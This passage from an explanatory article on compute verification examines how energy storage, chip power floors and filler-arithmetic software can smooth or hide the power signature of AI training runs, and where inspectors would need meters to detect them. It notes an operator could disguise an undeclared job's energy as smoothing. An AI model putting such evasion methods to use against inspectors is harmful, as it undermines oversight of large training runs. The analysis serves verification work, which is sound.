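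Storage hardly changes the energy total. Choukse and colleagues assume that storage wastes no energy, while Kimpson and colleagues point out that every cycle loses a little. If storage loses 10% of the energy that passes through it, the loss over 90 days is about 0.6 GWh, or 0.6% of the run's 90 GWh. An inspector could therefore still get a good energy total even if storage completely hid the cadence.

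A large battery can also hide slower changes. If a chip failure cuts the load from 42 to 10 MW for 15 minutes, the battery could absorb the unused 8 MWh, and the utility's interval data wouldn't show the interruption. The Bowling Green batteries could absorb dozens of such interruptions before filling up. They couldn't hide the run itself for long, since they hold only enough energy to supply 42 MW for 16 hours.

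### Smoothing that uses more energy

Two other methods work on the chips instead of storing energy, and they change the total energy used. Nvidia's GB200 chips have a setting that stops their power from falling below a chosen floor, up to 90% of the chip's rated maximum. When Choukse and colleagues simulated the 90% floor on their recorded power trace, energy use rose by 10.5%. If the same increase applied to the whole example site, the run would use about 99 GWh instead of 90, and an inspector might mistake the extra 9 GWh for additional computation.

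Software can get a similar effect by giving the chips extra arithmetic during the pauses. Choukse and colleagues built such a system, called Firefly, which slowed the main job by less than 5%. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes another. The extra arithmetic is usually worthless, but Choukse and colleagues note that it could be a useful lower-priority job. A power meter can't distinguish the two, so an operator could claim that the energy used by a second, undeclared job went into smoothing.

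It isn't clear which method will become standard. Oracle says the smoothing built into some Nvidia racks wears out after one to two years, depending on use, and prefers its own software. Choukse and colleagues expect the GB200 feature to last a reasonable part of a chip's typical five-year life, but say only real use will confirm this. They recommend combining chip-level smoothing with energy storage in each rack. An inspector should ask which methods a site used and when, because each affects the records differently.

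Partial smoothing doesn't defeat a good detector. A 90% floor would still let the computing load vary by about a tenth, so the example site's swing might shrink from 12 to 4 MW, and a PMU on its line could still record that. In their simulations, Kimpson and colleagues filled in the low-power phase, and their detector still found every run. They also simulated equipment between the chips and the meter that removed a narrow band of frequencies around the cadence. Removing half the swing reduced detection by at most 2 percentage points. Removing 90 to 100% at the worst frequencies cut detection to between 45 and 63%. They didn't simulate energy storage large enough to flatten the load completely, because that would leave nothing to detect at the meter.

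### Where the meter would have to sit

The inspector needs a meter between the battery and the chips to recover a cadence that the battery has removed. At a site with one large battery yard, that means metering the cables from the yard to the computer halls. Kimpson and colleagues suggest metering the battery itself instead. The battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training run to keep the boundary reading flat, so its own power shows the cadence. Either meter would need to take at least two readings a second, like the one at the boundary.

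Storage inside the racks is harder for an inspector to deal with, because the meter would have to go inside the rack too, after the storage, where it is closer to the company's secrets and the operator has more chances to interfere with it. Choukse and colleagues consider the rack the best place for storage, partly because the equipment that converts alternating to direct current is already there. At 120 kW per rack, the example site's 35 MW of computing equipment would fill about 290 racks. The inspector could find one large run by metering a random selection of racks that the operator couldn't predict, because power use rises and falls in the same rhythm in every rack in the run. Finding a run that occupied only a few racks would take many more meters.

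Moving the meter closer to the chips helps less when the chips smooth their own power draw, by keeping it above a set minimum or by running extra arithmetic. The draw is then nearly steady, so even a meter beside the chip would record only the remaining variation.

Utilities don't own meters in any of these places, so their archives can't supply more frequent readings for a past run. The site's battery controllers and rack power supplies may have logged them, but the operator normally controls those logs. Battery manufacturers often monitor large installations remotely and may have copies. Whether those copies count as outside evidence depends on the manufacturer's ties to the operator. The batteries at xAI's Colossus came from Tesla, and Elon Musk runs both companies.
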